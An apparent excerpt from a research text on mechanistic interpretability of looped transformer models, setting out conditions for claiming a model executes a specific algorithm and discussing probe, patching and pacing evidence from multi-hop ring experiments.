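Step supervision can make a value readable on schedule without making the model depend on it, so a claim that a looped model runs an algorithm needs more than a neat probe map. It should meet these conditions:

- The researcher names the algorithm, its intermediate values and the main rivals before probing.
- Probes find those values in the predicted order, and do better than the same probes on the embedded input and on an untrained model.
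- Changing an intermediate value makes the model continue from the new value and reach the answer that the algorithm would then give.
- The pace measured on some problems predicts when the model will finish longer ones, and which parts it will get wrong if the loop stops early.
- The researcher reports how many training runs pass, including those that solved the task in some other way.

Zhang and colleagues follow part of this standard. They recognise that the state may contain an answer before the output head can decode it, so they make claims about mechanism only for models where patching confirms the decoded pace.

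A defender of the algorithmic view could object that the fourth condition is too strict. A program remains the same program on a faster processor, so a model that performs two steps per iteration, or performs the steps in a different order, should still count. This is right when the number of steps per iteration is constant, and the claim then only has to state that number.

Reordering is acceptable where the algorithm leaves the order open. In the variable networks of Altabaa and colleagues, for example, two formulas that don't depend on each other can be computed in either order. A doubling scan, however, computes products that the serial method never forms, so it is more than a reordering. Calling the two methods the same algorithm would hide a difference that probes and patches can detect.

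The reply fails if the researcher may choose the schedule after seeing the probe results, because a model that jumps to the answer in its last iteration would then also count as running the algorithm, with every step made at once. The schedule has to come from one set of problems and hold on another. Two of the 4 × 8 ring runs made hop h in iteration h + 1 on four-hop questions. By that rule, an eight-hop question would take nine iterations, but the model has only eight. The runs that solved eight-hop questions finished in time by making two hops in one iteration, so the defensible claim about them is that they make the hops in order but at a changing pace.
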